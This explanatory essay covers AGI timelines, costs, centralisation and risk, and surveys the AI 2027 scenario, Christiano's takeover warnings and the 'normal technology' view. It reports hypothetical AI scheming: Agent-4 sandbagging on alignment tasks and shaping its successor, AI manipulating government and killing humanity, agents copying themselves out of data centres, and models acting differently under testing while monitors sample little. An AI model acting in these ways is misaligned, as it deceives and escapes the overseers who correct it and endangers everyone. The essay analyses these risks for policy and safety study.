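# How Dangerous AGI Would Arrive: Timelines, Costs, Centralisation, Agency and the Tails of the Outcome Distribution

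## From whether dangerous AI is possible to how it would arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Several of the world's largest technology companies are trying to build it, and some of the people who expect them to succeed also expect the result to be dangerous. Arguments about the danger used to start with whether a machine could ever think at a human level, but that is now much less disputed. In *Keep the Future Human*, a long essay against building AGI, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes a strong scientific consensus that it is possible, and many who reject his conclusions would agree with him on this point. They disagree with him about how soon such systems would arrive, how much they would cost, how many actors would control them, how independently they would act, and how likely an extreme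 outcome would be.

### What the terms cover

Published definitions of AGI differ widely in how much they require. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by whether the AI must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important part of what humans can do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with tests adapted from human psychology in ten equally weighted areas such as reasoning, memory and perception. Aguirre's definition of full AGI is more demanding than either of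 these, since it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people.

*A Definition of AGI* includes no test of whether a system acts on its own initiative. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of competing definitions, finds that this exclusion is implicit in the design but never stated as a position. A machine could therefore score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and still not count as AGI under Aguirre's. A forecast date for "AGI" means little unless we know which definition the forecaster used.

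Superintelligence is AI much better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dangerous AI is a separate category, defined by its effects. It is AI able to cause or enable harm on the scale of a society or more, through misuse, accident or loss of human control, and it need not be general. Hendrycks and colleagues list several strategically important kinds of AI that could come before or after AGI. Among them are "pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a new, infectious and virulent pathogen, and "cyberwarfare AI", which could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks on power grids or financial systems. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert with bad intentions needs a model that is strong in biology, and that its skill at unrelated tasks such as poetry doesn't matter. Because AI progress has been jagged, superhuman in some areas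 and poor in others, Transformer expects the first society-wide risks to come from systems that excel in one dangerous field and are mediocre elsewhere.

Transformer does reserve one danger, loss of control, for AGI proper. But even loss of control may not require AGI, just as an army can win a war without being superior in every respect. Nintil's blog essay *Set Sail For Fail?* points out that a system competing with people for resources would need planning, memory and speed, but wouldn't need to be able to write poetry, make bagels or do laundry.

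### What the possibility argument proves

The case that human-level AI is possible starts from the human brain. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues from three premises. First, the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose law-governed parts interact in law-governed ways. Second, people will eventually be able to emulate that machine, because they can in principle simulate physical processes as closely as they like. Third, an emulation good enough to reproduce a person's approximate patterns of behaviour would amount to human-level AI. He concludes that human-level AI will exist unless something prevents people from using this ability. The argument doesn't depend on engineers actually copying a brain, because the emulation serves to show that the laws of physics permit human-level AI. David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computation, gave a different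 argument for the same possibility in an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012). He argues that, under the laws of physics, a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate the behaviour of any physical object in arbitrarily fine detail.

Philosophers have attacked each premise. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that no algorithm can reproduce human thought, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that the brain does not work by following symbolic rules. Chalmers replies that the brain could still be mechanical in either case. If it uses some non-algorithmic quantum process, as Penrose believes, engineers could build a device that uses the same process. John Searle and Ned Block objected that a perfect emulation might behave intelligently and yet have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. That is the right measure for assessing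 danger, since a pathogen infects people whether or not its designer was conscious. The main remaining objection is that something non-physical does part of the brain's work, which is coherent but a large assumption to make in order to dismiss AI risk.

Yet the argument proves little about the future. Chalmers put his timescale at "within centuries". In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he gave it somewhat better than even odds of arriving before 2100. Deutsch was equally sure of the principle, but his premises are consistent with a breakthrough either next year or next century. He wrote in 2012 that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and in the same essay he thought it plausible that researchers were a single idea away from the breakthrough.

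Price and ownership play no part in the argument, because it assumes "enough" time and memory. An emulation that consumed a country's electricity would satisfy it, and so would a program on a phone. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention as "defeaters", things that would keep people from using a capacity they have. How feasible active prevention is depends on how many people would have to be stopped and what they would need to obtain first.

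The possibility of advanced AI does not by itself make it dangerous. Nintil breaks the standard argument for catastrophic risk into three steps: people can and will develop advanced AI, its goals will conflict with human survival, and it will win the resulting contest. Only the first step concerns possibility, and the last depends heavily on the AI's surroundings. Nintil observes that a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, whereas the same machine in a society with anonymous cloud-computing accounts and online relationships would have many ways to act.

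### Five quantities, and the computing behind them

Five quantities cover most of what the argument that dangerous AI is possible leaves out. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a defined capability arrives, and so over how long people have to prepare. Cost is the price of building the first dangerous system, copying it and running it. Centralisation is how few actors can build, hold or direct the most capable systems. Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals over many steps without direction at each one, and it determines whether the threat comes from a person using the system or from the system itself. The tails of the outcome distribution are the probabilities of results far worse or far better than the typical one. In a fat tail, probability falls so slowly as outcomes become more extreme that rare outcomes can dominate the average.

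All of these depend in some way on how developers make and run their models. Almost all important modern AI consists of neural networks. A network is essentially a list of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights. Aguirre explains training as repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the network improves its numerical score on some task. Nobody writes the resulting skill down as a set of instructions, which is one reason developers cannot fully predict what they will get. Inference means running the finished model on a new question or job. Developers pay for training before the model earns anything, while the cost of inference grows with use.

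Compute is the computing work that either activity takes, usually counted in arithmetic operations. More compute in training tends to give a more capable model, but so do better methods, and researchers combine the two in a single figure:

effective compute = training compute × gain from algorithmic progress

Suppose a company trains its next model with four times the compute of its last one, using new methods that need only a third as much compute to reach any given capability. Its effective compute, which counts both changes, has grown twelvefold. The same methods also let anyone match last year's capability for a third of last year's computing bill.

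### Two worlds

Dangerous AI could be equally possible in two worlds but arrive differently in each. In world A, it arrives in two years, costs tens of billions of dollars, and three firms hold it. In world B, it arrives in twenty years and runs on ordinary hardware.

In world A, a government has only three companies to regulate. Each has its own data centres, and their specialised chips come from a handful of manufacturers. Aguirre's whole programme relies on conditions like these. He proposes that developers report the compute they use, that governments cap it by law and through security features in the chips, and that inspectors verify compliance through the hardware supply chain. But the government has only two years. It would be hard to pass a law and staff a regulator in that time, and harder still to solve the scientific problem of getting such systems to reliably do what their makers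 intend. Having so few firms also has a drawback, since Aguirre counts the concentration of power in a few giant companies among the main dangers.

In world B, twenty years would allow for a good deal of research, several rounds of legislation and some mistakes, but once dangerous systems arrive, there is no single point at which to control access to them. If each holder of such a system has, independently, a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, then three holders produce about a 3% chance of at least one disaster. A thousand holders make it all but certain (the chance that none occurs is 0.99 to the thousandth power, or about one in 23,000). Real holders are neither independent nor equally reckless, but the risk would still very likely rise with their number. Safety in world B therefore has to come from defences that work even after somebody has misbehaved. Nintil calls this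 resilience, and suggests that it may be easier to achieve than AI systems that reliably share human aims.

Knowing only that dangerous AI is possible isn't enough to choose a policy, because the right policy for one world fails in the other. A cap on giant training runs would restrict dangerous development in world A but not in world B, where nobody needs a giant run. A twenty-year research programme suits world B but would deliver its results eighteen years too late in world A.

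One world may also turn into the other. As a purely hypothetical example, if better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year while the price of computing stayed the same, a system that cost $20 billion to train in year two would cost about $20 million in year twelve. A mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could then afford it. World A's few points of control would be temporary in that case, and a government could estimate how long it had to use them from how fast the cost was falling.

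The example varies only three of the five quantities, and adding agency changes the job again. If the systems in world A pursue goals of their own, someone has to monitor them as well as inspect the three firms for human misconduct.

### Whether "general intelligence" means anything

Some critics reject the concept of AGI, and with it the question of how dangerous AGI would arrive. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, Milton Mueller describes AGI as an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. According to a summary by Tess Malone of Georgia Tech, safety calls for focused rules in particular fields rather than one giant AI law, with doctors regulating medical AI and lawyers dealing with copyright. If the concept is empty, we can hardly treat the possibility of AGI as settled, because the term doesn't refer to anything definite.

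The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a philosophical version of the complaint in a passage that Nintil quotes. He finds most accounts of AGI either circular ("smarter than humans in every way") or mystical. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so he thinks there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and he expects only "better and better gadgets". Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, make a similar argument using chess. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player in history, loses to programs that are not hard to write, and people think him good at chess only because they compare him with other people. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans are specialists at the tasks that mattered for their survival and cannot see their own blind spots. They also cite the "no free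 lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He says the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have finite time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are probably right, but an AI need not be the best at every conceivable problem to be worrying. Nintil's reply to Pinker is more relevant because it accepts his definition of intelligence as the attainment of goals in an environment. By that definition, one system can attain more kinds of goals than another in the same environment, as humans do compared with monkeys and parrots, and a machine could outdo humans in the same way. Specialised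 programs would still be better at their specialities, but a general system could build and use them, as people do.

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks that humans cannot do. They don't define "useful". Anyone who fears AGI has at least as much reason to fear such a system.

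Measurement offers a second, weaker defence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that psychologists already have a definition of general intelligence, which the AI debate has largely ignored. It is based on a factor called *g*, derived from how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. However, Pinker expressly exempts *g* from his complaint, and a pattern in how people differ need not hold for machines. The results in *A Definition of AGI* suggest that it does not. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Its total of 57%, up from 27% for GPT-4, averages abilities that would not differ so widely in a person. The paper also recommends reporting the whole profile alongside the total. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) likewise proposes assessing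 systems across a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities.

The critics' case against the term "AGI" therefore has practical force. A commentary in *Nature* in early 2026 declared that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are already AGI by the standard people apply to each other. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, disputed this. Both sides were looking at the same machines, and the risk to the power grid is the same whichever side is right. One can ask whether a given model can plan an attack on the grid, what it costs and how many people have it without using the term. Mueller's preference for rules field by field suits many narrow harms. It fits less well where one model works in every field, because no single profession is then responsible for what the model can do.

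### Whether uncertainty is enough

The opposite complaint is that all this detail is unnecessary. In a January 2026 forum post, *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell offers what he calls an ultra-minimal argument. He holds that superintelligence is only a matter of time, and that reasonable uncertainty requires giving it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years, let alone ten. He thinks the stakes are so high that no one can be confident humanity would survive long afterwards, and that even a gradual transition could leave people without power over their own affairs. He concludes that a 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive is a credible near-term risk that warrants urgent investigation and precaution. Chalmers similarly said in 2010 that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion deserves thought.

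A commenter, fergusq, asked where the 1% comes from. Fergusq argued that the chance of superintelligence appearing in any particular decade starts far below 1%, and saw hardly any evidence for raising it. Language models, fergusq thought, lack the ability to notice what they cannot do and efficiently learn it, and progress on a technology that does not lead to superintelligence is no evidence that superintelligence is near. Chappell answered that a decade deserves a larger share of the probability if recent progress has been startling and a fair number of experts take the prospect seriously. Fergusq countered with Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 warned against exaggerated ideas of Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer. Progress must have seemed very rapid to her, fergusq argued, yet a general-purpose electronic computer was still a century away. Chappell accepted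 the example but denied that it undermined his argument, because Lovelace could have been 99% sure of hitting an obstacle and still have left 1% for the alternative.

Another participant, David Mathers, tried to estimate a starting probability. He assumed a 25% chance that AGI would arrive in the next hundred years, which is 2.5% per decade if spread evenly. To be cautious, he divided the figure for the coming decade by five, and he still thought the resulting 0.5% was worth worrying about. He admitted that 25% might be much too high.

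Chappell has the stronger argument on the narrow point. To get well below 1%, fergusq must be more than 99% sure both that current methods lead nowhere relevant and that nobody will find the missing idea within ten years, and what fergusq calls an "estimation" cannot justify that much confidence. But the demand for evidence is sound, because "nobody can rule it out" applies to any number of imagined catastrophes. Dangerous AI differs from those because there is evidence about its dynamics, namely the rate of progress, the money going in and what the systems can already do.

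The conclusion also doesn't settle how much precaution is justified. Suppose the chance of superintelligence within ten years is 1%, and the chance that it then destroys humanity is one in ten, giving a total risk of one in a thousand. Another commenter in the thread put the risk of human extinction over the same ten years at one in ten million, ten thousand times lower, and still favoured some investigation and precaution, though without the urgency. At one in a thousand, reporting rules for large training runs are a small enough burden to be worth having. It is much less clear that a halt to the whole industry would be worthwhile, and the answer depends on whether a halt could work, which is again the question of worlds A and B. Chappell leaves the form of the response open, since he was writing for people who think the subject not worth discussing at all. Fergusq further objected that,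 even granting the 1%, safety work is futile because nobody can study or regulate a technology without knowing what it will be. That objection is a claim about how dangerous AI would arrive, and it is much weaker if the dangerous systems descend from present ones.

Yarrow Bouchard pointed out that if the next decade passes without superintelligence, the person who said 2% and the person who said 0.002% can both claim to have been right, so their dispute is not quite scientific. Bouchard took this as a reason to distrust such forecasts. It is also a reason to argue about narrower questions on which a forecaster can be proved wrong within a year or two, such as how far the price of a fixed capability falls in a year, how many companies can train a leading model, and how long a task an AI can finish unaided.

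## The view that AI will soon speed up its own development

Some of the people most worried about dangerous AI expect AI to soon take over the research that produces better AI, a forecast that could prove wrong within a year or two. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published the most detailed version of this view. Its members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who tops the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, holds a similar view. He once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, and later ran safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

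Proponents of this view argue that an AI that matched the best AI researchers could help build a better AI researcher, which could then build a better one still. This process is called recursive self-improvement. If each round speeds up the next by enough, the result is an intelligence explosion, in which years of ordinary progress fit into months.

### How research passes from people to machines

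On this view, AI will automate coding first. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Company disclosures, many of them collected in the Apollo Research report *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), suggest that this point is not far off. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

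The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much it speeds up development, and estimates of the speed-up vary widely. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated a speed-up of about four times on average. A study published that February by METR, an independent evaluator, found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of two times.

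An experiment in AI research is mostly software. A researcher writes code, runs it on chips and reads off a score. Agents can practise this work repeatedly because a computer can grade much of it. This is partly why the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came round in the autumn of 2026 to the view that AI will soon speed up its own development. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) describes watching AI advance in fields with checkable answers and asking what that implied for AI research. Agents already run some projects almost alone. In one at Anthropic, they designed every experiment, and people did little of importance beyond setting the direction.

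Setting the direction of research is the last part to be automated. Forecasters call this skill "research taste", the sense of which questions and experiments are worth the computing time. It is harder to train than coding because results take longer to appear and there are fewer examples to learn from. AI is taking on more of this work too. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. The figure is uncertain because Anthropic does the classifying itself, and Pistillo and colleagues find that people still set the higher-level goals and approve the most important decisions. Once agents also do this job better than people, they amount to a superhuman AI researcher, and a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human team without AI.

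Companies could automate only part of AI development, but each step they automate gives them more reason to automate the next. Suppose a project takes ten days, nine for coding and one for deciding what to do. While people write the code, an agent that cuts the deciding to half a day shortens the project by only 5%. Once agents do the coding in almost no time, saving that half-day cuts the project's length in half. Human decisions are then the bottleneck, and Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions already spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. A company that keeps people in charge of the slow steps also has to worry about rivals that automate them.

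### Why checking falls behind

The early gains go to very few organisations, because AI companies use their strongest agents internally before anyone else can. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, too many for human staff to read everything they did. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of those. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that this is at most around one in a million of all transcripts.

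Sampling so little of the agents' work would be reasonable if the monitors were reliable and the agents trustworthy, but neither has been established. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, and standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The serious danger is what Apollo's report calls a "misalignment cycle", in which an agent with the wrong goals works on the training data or safety tests for its successor, and the successor ends up with similar goals and more ability. As the work becomes more abstract, people may lose track of both which goals the agents are pursuing and how.

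At that point a few executives and officials have to decide whether to stop, with ambiguous evidence and a competitor close behind. To keep them from facing the decision under those conditions, the AI Futures Project recommends a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China. Thomas Larsen, one of its researchers, wants the transition to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a domestic slowdown would not be enough. He does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligence, so he thinks many years of delay are necessary, far more than the American lead over China allows.

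### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known account of the whole chain is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a story that describes month by month how a fictional American company called OpenBrain might automate its own research. Kokotajlo and colleagues meant it as a forecast and gave their goal as "predictive accuracy". They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again.

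The story begins in 2025 with agents that are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable at work. OpenBrain builds the largest data centres and concentrates on models that are good at AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 speeds up algorithmic progress by 50% compared with progress without AI. China is short of chips and brings its best researchers together in a single national effort.

In the scenario, Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027, and Chinese spies steal it in February. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human programmer working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold, however, because experiments still need chips and extra programmers bring diminishing returns. According to the scenario's *Footnotes*, about half of past AI progress came from greater computing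 power, so a fourfold speedup in algorithmic progress only doubles the overall rate. Over the following months, the algorithmic speedup reaches tenfold. Most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful, and each morning they find that a week's progress has happened overnight.

Agent-4 arrives in September. Each copy is better at AI research than any person, and 300,000 of them produce a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks far more than honesty, which the trainers could check only in narrow areas. As a result, Agent-4 has the wrong goals. It aims to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it treats its makers' rules as obstacles. The safety team grows suspicious when adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks. Noise would normally make a model worse, so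 the result suggests that Agent-4 has been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that a real company would miss the signs.

In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times* in October, and a joint committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese project is two months behind, and the committee votes six to four to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most of the senior government, and OpenBrain has superintelligence by the end of the year. Agent-5 avoids an open coup because people could still shut it down. It works through existing institutions until it has enough robots to do without people, then kills everyone with a biological weapon.

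AI 2027 also has a gentler ending, in which OpenBrain returns to a weaker model that it can monitor, brings in outside researchers and builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. Most people live well, but only because the committee chooses to use its power kindly. In both endings, ten people decide humanity's future in a few weeks and get much of their information from the AI systems they are supposed to be judging.

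The 2027 in the title was the authors' single most likely year for AGI. Their median dates, by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2035. Readers often took the title for a firm prediction, and in November 2025 the authors moved their explanation of the dates from a footnote to the front of the scenario.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, it was November 2027. Lifland's median was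 then January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

Three months later METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded that all of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The group deserves credit for publishing each change, but an estimate that moves by years within a few months rests on thin evidence and could move back in the next report.

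### Christiano's warning

In a podcast interview released on 16 November 2026, Paul Christiano said of the chance of an AI takeover over the coming year that "we are looking more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also saw "something like maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers stay on the current path and do not slow down. He put the takeover risk significantly above 10% if they go at full speed without precautions that would slow them down.

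If a takeover within the year requires superintelligence, and superintelligence has a one-in-three chance, then an overall takeover risk above 10% means a risk above 30% if superintelligence arrives. Christiano therefore regards losing control as too likely a result of success for a company to treat it as a remote accident.

Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he stressed he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. He wants developers, including OpenAI, to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least several months. Otherwise, if a company slowed down for safety, someone else could steal its work and carry on. He admits that few people share this position. He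 was influenced by METR's finding about Anthropic and by the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

His immediate worry is the same chain that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him at length on automation raising both the quality and the quantity of AI research labour. He thinks companies' risk assessment is too immature for them to notice in time that something has gone wrong.

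The takeover Christiano imagines is more abrupt than the one in AI 2027. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises it as a much larger version of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A swarm of agents inside a company gains effective control of it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and finally the government. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered this kind of escape possible but less likely, since a system that already runs a company's research has much to lose if it is caught escaping. The disagreement matters for defence, because stopping AIs from copying themselves out of data centres would help against Christiano's swarm but do little about Agent-5, the AI in AI 2027 that people invite into government.

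According to Patel's summary, Christiano holds that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have a mix of abilities that leaves people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it, even if it knew a great deal about code and very little about running a country or a factory. He expects superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience and to cross the "sim-to-real gap", the drop in performance when a system moves from simulated practice to real tasks. On this account, how fast the system learns after it leaves the data centre matters much more than what it knew beforehand.

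Kokotajlo makes a related argument in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Current models need far more data than people do to learn a skill, and he expects that weakness to "melt away relatively quickly" once automated research speeds up. AI would then learn quickly from all sorts of experience. This answers the objection only if researchers can improve learning efficiency with the chips and data they already have. It also leaves open how long it takes to get that experience, since even a fast learner has to wait for a factory to be built or a medical trial to end.

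Christiano does not think anyone has a dependable way to control such a system. Better graders, and fixes for models that cheat to earn a high training score, should help for the next few generations of models. But he gives each current approach at most even odds of working on superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI systems will solve the problem during the intelligence explosion, which would mean trusting safety research done by systems whose own safety is in doubt.

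### What the view implies for the five quantities

The timeline is short, and the later stages are shorter than the earlier ones. AI 2027 puts superintelligence nine months after the superhuman coder, which is less than half the time the government has in world A.

The first dangerous system is extremely expensive to develop, but running copies of it is much cheaper. In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on its data centres by late 2025, and running all 200,000 copies of its Agent-3 system takes only 6% of its computing power. High entry costs keep the number of leading developers small, at least for the months that matter.

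It is less certain how small the group of leading developers would be. AI 2027 has one dominant American company, OpenBrain, whereas *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a variant of the scenario, gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. A month's lead matters more during an intelligence explosion, because at Agent-4's pace a month brings about as much algorithmic progress as four years did before. The leader therefore has a strong reason to keep going, and would lose first place if it paused for six weeks to investigate a warning.

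The systems must also have considerable agency, because a company that wants to automate research needs agents that can pursue a goal for weeks without instructions. Whether they would develop goals hostile to their makers is a separate question, and Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that their account of a model's inner workings is speculative. The outcome could be extreme even without such goals. In the gentler ending, the AI obeys, and a committee of ten ends up with power over everyone else.

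This view puts a large share of the probability in the tails. Both endings of AI 2027 are extreme, one with human extinction and the other with rapid prosperity under a tiny ruling group. Once the acceleration has begun, a world much like the present with somewhat better software is hard to reach.

### Which steps carry the rest

Pistillo and colleagues argue that even if recursive self-improvement never takes off, companies could lose control of their agents by giving unreliable systems more authority than people can supervise. This loss of control could happen over a decade, leaving time to notice and correct mistakes.

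The compressed timetable, by contrast, requires agents to automate nearly all of the research, because any slow human step holds back the rest. The automated research must then speed up further research. The few weeks for a decision, the value of a one-month lead and the hope of fixing alignment partway through all depend on that feedback. So does Kokotajlo's and Christiano's answer to the data-centre objection, at least on any short schedule.

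Kokotajlo is more guarded about how much automation would speed up AI research than about the automation itself. He told Patel that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not to come in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot, "although I do think there's some uncertainty there". In a footnote, AI 2027 calls its fourfold speed-up an uncertain best guess. In August 2026 the group revised its forecasting model to include the time it takes to train a new AI before a better method brings any benefit, which made very fast intelligence explosions less likely in the model.

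Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who debated Kokotajlo, doubts that better software alone can keep the loop going on a fixed stock of chips and data. He puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Someone who thought companies had an 80% chance of automating AI research in that time would still need to put the chance that the loop then keeps going at about 63% to reach even odds of an explosion. No company has yet run a fully automated research programme that could test that estimate.

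## The view that deployment and physical limits will slow the change

A company could fully automate its own research without changing how hospitals, courts and factories work. People who expect a slow transition disagree about its cause. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use across an economy, will take decades however capable AI systems become. Ege Erdil, the Google DeepMind researcher who debated Kokotajlo, argues that shortages of chips, data and practice will slow the growth of capability, meaning what AI systems can do, though he expects AI to transform the economy eventually.

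### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is named after *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on what people and institutions do with it, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI's effects to be transformative and to take decades.

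Their argument depends on distinguishing several stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into products. Diffusion follows, as individuals take up a product and then organisations and laws adapt to it. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with programming. The language model is the invention, and a code editor with AI built in is the product. Early adopters use it to make simple apps, and extreme personalisation of software comes only with the last stage, adaptation. A sudden advance in invention does not shorten the delays in the later stages.

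Electricity is the main precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on Paul David's history of electrification, in which dynamos were widespread but had no visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners who switched to electricity gained little until they redesigned the whole factory around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. These changes took experimentation in one industry after another, and a better dynamo would not have helped much.

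### Why costly mistakes slow development

Some applications have become very easy to build. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, where better technology lets them drive in harder conditions, which yields better data for the next version. But that loop took more than two decades, because a car's mistakes can kill people, so developers could expand each round of testing only a little.

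Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting problem the "capability-reliability gap", and an average score can hide it. An agent that completes 90% of its work might always succeed at nine jobs and always fail at a tenth, or it might fail at any of the ten jobs one time in ten. A business could hand over nine jobs in the first case, but in the second it would have to check everything. Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote a paper that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

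Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each workplace. Privacy rules limit how far developers can use one company's experience to train another company's system. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and societies restrict how many of these developers can run. We can learn little about these obstacles from test scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but the exam rewards memorised knowledge, and a lawyer's hardest work has no single correct answer to grade.

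In a passage that the AI Futures Project later criticised, Narayanan and Kapoor reported on about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because people can understand them. More complex models sometimes failed badly. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

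### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor focus less on whether AI surpasses human intelligence than on whether it gains power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans are biologically almost the same as their pre-technological ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI and people who are using AI. The distinction between intelligence and power remains central to Narayanan's case, as in his October 2026 interview on The Ezra Klein Show, titled *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

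Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely. But greater capability leads to a loss of control only if AI systems acquire a great deal of power and then act against human interests. People who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining power. A company can audit a system before using it, monitor it at work, give it only the permissions its job requires, and require it to perform well in minor work before trusting it with consequential decisions. Nuclear reactors already have tightly limited automatic controls for the parts that need superhuman speed, while people run the plant.

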